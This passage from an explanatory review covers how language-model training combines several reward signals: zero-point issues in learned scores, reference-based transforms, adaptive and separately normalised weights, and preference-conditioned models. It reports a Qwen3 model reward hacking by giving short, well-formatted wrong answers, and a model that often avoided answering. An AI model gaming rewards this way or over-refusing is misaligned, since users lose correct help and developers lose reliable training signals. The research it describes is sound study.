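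This optimises ESR, treating each answer as a run. SER would rarely suit a developer here, because refusing one person does not undo the harm of telling another how to make the gas. Under SER, a model that alternates between the instructions and the refusal averages (3, 2.5), so its minimum is 2.5, higher than the 2 for safety advice.

The simplification depends on scoring each answer separately. If a model instead collects rewards throughout a long task, it must again keep track of past rewards to maximize a non-linear function of the totals.

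### Scores without a natural zero

Learned scores create a different problem, because the Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 6 to the harmlessness score of every answer to a question changes none of the predictions, so the comparisons cannot show which set of scores is right. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that such models can recover the true reward only up to an additive constant. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this constant can differ for every prompt.

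A weighted sum is unaffected, because every answer to the same question gains the same amount and the ranking stays the same. A minimum, product or threshold can change completely. After adding 6 to harmlessness in the example, the scores are:

| Answer | Scores | Equal weights | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | (9, 3) | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Refusal | (−3, 14) | 5.5 | −3 | −42 |
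| Safety advice | (2, 8) | 5 | 2 | 16 |

The minimum and the product are now highest for the instructions, although the reward models predict the same human choices as before. Before the shift, the three answers had products of −27, −24 and 4, so the product was also highest for the safety advice.

Comparisons fix the size of the differences between scores, so a one-point lead always means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. But this measures how reliably people choose that answer, not how much the difference matters. Raters may agree almost unanimously that one answer is slightly more polite, but be divided over a dangerous error that few of them notice. Equal weights on two learned scores therefore don't mean that the two aims are equally important.

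### Measuring from a reference answer

Wang and colleagues fix the zero by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference can be a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and estimated the score that 85% of such answers fall below. Any shift affects the answer and the reference equally, so it cancels out. The utility function is

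u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙʳᵉᶠ),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) is the probability of preferring the answer to the reference. If the judgements on each aim are independent for a given prompt and answer, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats every reference. The function rises almost in a straight line well below the reference and flattens above it.

For example, suppose one answer beats each of the two references with 90% probability, while another beats the first reference with 45% probability and the second with 99%. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for each answer, so a plain sum treats them as equally good. But the first answer has an 81% probability of beating both references, and the second has about 45%. With c = 1, training on the transformed scores therefore multiplies the model's probability of giving the first answer, relative to the second, by about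 1.8.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two aims. They compared the transformed scores with the best of nine weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. An answer counted as a success if it beat the earlier model's median on both aims. The transformed scores produced more successes, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers sampled up to 191 answers and picked the highest-scoring one.

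This is good evidence against even a tuned weighted sum, but only for users who need both aims at once. An answer that is excellent on one aim and slightly below the median on the other gets no credit in the test, though a user with linear utility might prefer it. A suitable reference was also essential, since in a separate test on helpfulness alone, using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw scores.

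Maura-Rivero and colleagues nevertheless used a fixed threshold of zero with some success. They left helpfulness unchanged and replaced the harmlessness score r with ln(r + 1) when r was above zero and 2r when it was below. In the original cleaning example, this gives 3 for the instructions, −0.8 for the refusal and 3.1 for the safety advice, which now narrowly scores highest.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and had a larger model judge its answers against those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the transformed version 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, but more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The experiment does not show a gain over a tuned weighted sum, because they tuned the transformation but kept the baseline's weights equal. Doubling the weight on harmlessness might have produced some of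 the same improvement.

Without the transformation's extra penalty below zero, the model often avoided answering, so its win rate for helpfulness fell to 7%. Without the flattening above zero, the model won 65% of the untied comparisons for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness.

Another option is to set minimum levels without using learned scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that works directly from comparisons, maximising one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable lower bounds. The method produced 1.3-billion-parameter models that did better than the baselines on every objective.

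### An early experiment with AI feedback

In 2024, an experiment compared many utility functions and found hardly any difference between them. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle and combined their scores in seven ways:

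- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human choices
- the minimum
- a softened minimum, which also gives some weight to the other scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement between scores
- a lower quantile, set at one third
- the median
- the Nash product

Williams trained three sizes of GPT-2, as well as Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, all far weaker than current models. For comparison, Williams also trained versions with a single preference model covering all the principles. Williams used GPT-4-Turbo to judge the results, and crowdworkers also compared two of the Llama models with the version trained on a single preference model in live conversations.

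Separating the principles helped. Crowdworkers preferred the multi-objective Llama model by a large margin, and the combined preference models for the medium-sized GPT-2 predicted human choices slightly better than a single preference model based on Llama, which has about 20 times as many parameters. But the advantage shrank as the trained models grew, and Williams could not tell whether the differences between utility functions were more than noise.

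The choice of function may still matter. Williams compared the fully trained models for all the functions only on the medium-sized GPT-2, and asked the judge which answer was better overall. A function that prevents rare but very bad answers might not stand out in such a test. The minimum, the quantile and the product also depend on the zero points of the learned scores, so they might have performed differently with a common reference.

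Only the sycophancy model received a negative fitted weight, a result that a single score would have hidden. Williams interprets it as a sign that people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answers. A developer can set this weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new feedback. Williams found that changing the weight this way slightly reduced agreement with the recorded choices, but it may bring the model closer to what people actually want.

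### When the easiest reward dominates training

A weighted sum can also fail when the objectives do not conflict. Suppose a model solving math problems gets separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a short answer. An answer with all three is best under any positive weights, so maximizing the weighted sum is the right goal. But format and length are much easier to learn than mathematics.

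Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. With the rewards weighted equally, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Once most of its answers were like this, it had few correct ones to learn from.

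Their remedy adjusts the weights during training, increasing them for rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. The table shows average results on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

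Equal weights gave a higher average of the three scores, so a user who valued them equally would prefer that model. The adaptive method is better for a user who cares mainly about accuracy. Such a user would not have chosen equal weights, so Yuan and colleagues also tried a fixed weighting that gave accuracy twice the weight of each of the other two objectives. The resulting model reached only 45.9% accuracy, still below the untrained model. This suggests that fixed weights were part of the problem, although they tested only one alternative weighting.

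The benefit of adaptive weights also depends on the training algorithm and the rewards. With PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, they raised accuracy only from 54.3% to 57.8%. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, the average score increased only from 78.9 to 79.5.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to GRPO, a common algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the results are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other passes both, the results are the same, so the model learns no more from the better answer.

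GDPO normalises the rewards separately before adding them. Passing both tests then gives 1.41 instead of 0.71. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, normalising the rewards separately raised its accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%.

Subtracting each reward's mean also removes any arbitrary zero point. But dividing by each reward's standard deviation makes the exchange rate between rewards vary from group to group. If only one answer in a group of 16 exceeds the length limit, the normalised rewards for passing and failing the length test differ by 4. If half of them exceed it, they differ by about 1.9. A weighted sum of normalised rewards is therefore not a fixed weighted sum of the original ones.

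Liu and colleagues also compared changing the weights with changing the form of the utility function. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to put correctness before brevity. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. If a is 1 for a correct answer and b is 1 for a short one, and both are otherwise 0, the utility function is

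u = a + ab.

When the reward for brevity is given only to correct answers, a short wrong answer scores 0 and a long correct one scores 1, whereas a sum with equal weights scores both as 1. With GDPO, this change was accompanied by a rise in accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The developers wanted this trade-off. Adjusting the weight on the conditional reward also had more predictable effects.

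### One model for many preferences

A language model can also take the weights as input, like the networks described earlier. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write them into the prompt, for instance "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They train a single model on the corresponding weighted sums of the rewards, focusing on the weights for which it currently performs worst.

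The Llama 2 7B model matched or exceeded 11 separately trained models on a set of safety-related prompts, and training took about 9 GPU hours instead of 102. When a user asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about local laws and licences if the weights were equal, and refused if all the weight was on harmlessness.

*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lets users steer a language model with non-linear utility functions. The method generates a varied library of strictly increasing utility functions and labels each training answer with the function under which the answer ranks highest. The model learns to associate each label with a style of answer. A user can choose a function by describing a target or rating a few examples.

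Twelve volunteers compared the non-linear model's answers to five prompts with those of a model that reads target scores in its prompt, and preferred the non-linear model's answers in 46 of 60 cases. It also made better trade-offs than separate models trained on weighted sums, and training took 11 GPU hours instead of 727 for ten preferences. However, Cheng and colleagues changed the training method as well as the utility function, so the improvement may not come from non-linearity.

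### Users with different values

The main argument for these methods is that people disagree about what makes an answer good. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on aligning AI with people whose values differ, argues that a vector of rewards can represent several values, and that a set of policies lets the system adapt to a new user without retraining. It cites an agent that watches for signs of displeasure, apologises, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and switches to another policy.

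Some decisions affect many people at once, so the system cannot give each person a different policy. The paper suggests giving each person a utility function over the shared objectives, then combining the resulting utilities with a second function that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. For a chatbot, the objectives might be factuality, creativity and safety, and the second function would balance the utilities of people who prioritise them differently.

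The paper acknowledges that defining a utility function for everyone is likely to be very difficult, and that such a function may reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. Voting on a set of policies takes time and has well-known limits. Existing feedback comes from too narrow a range of people, and most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives. Most studies use two to four, whereas one prominent theory of human values would need ten.

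The zero-point problem also applies here. To find the worst-off person, the designer has to compare different people's utilities, but each person's preference comparisons don't determine the zero of their score. The Nash product doesn't require a common unit, but it still requires a meaningful zero for each person.

Some methods avoid choosing a utility function. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) present an algorithm that converges to a point where no objective can improve without worsening another, and test it on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. But reaching such a point does not ensure a good compromise, since both the instructions and the refusal in the cleaning example are on the Pareto front.

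Letting users set the weights is reasonable for humour or length, which mostly affect the person reading the answer. Harmlessness also protects other people. If users could set its weight to zero, one who asked how to make a toxic gas would get instructions, and the gas might harm someone else. The developer or a regulator therefore has to decide which limits apply to everyone and enforce them separately from the preferences users control.
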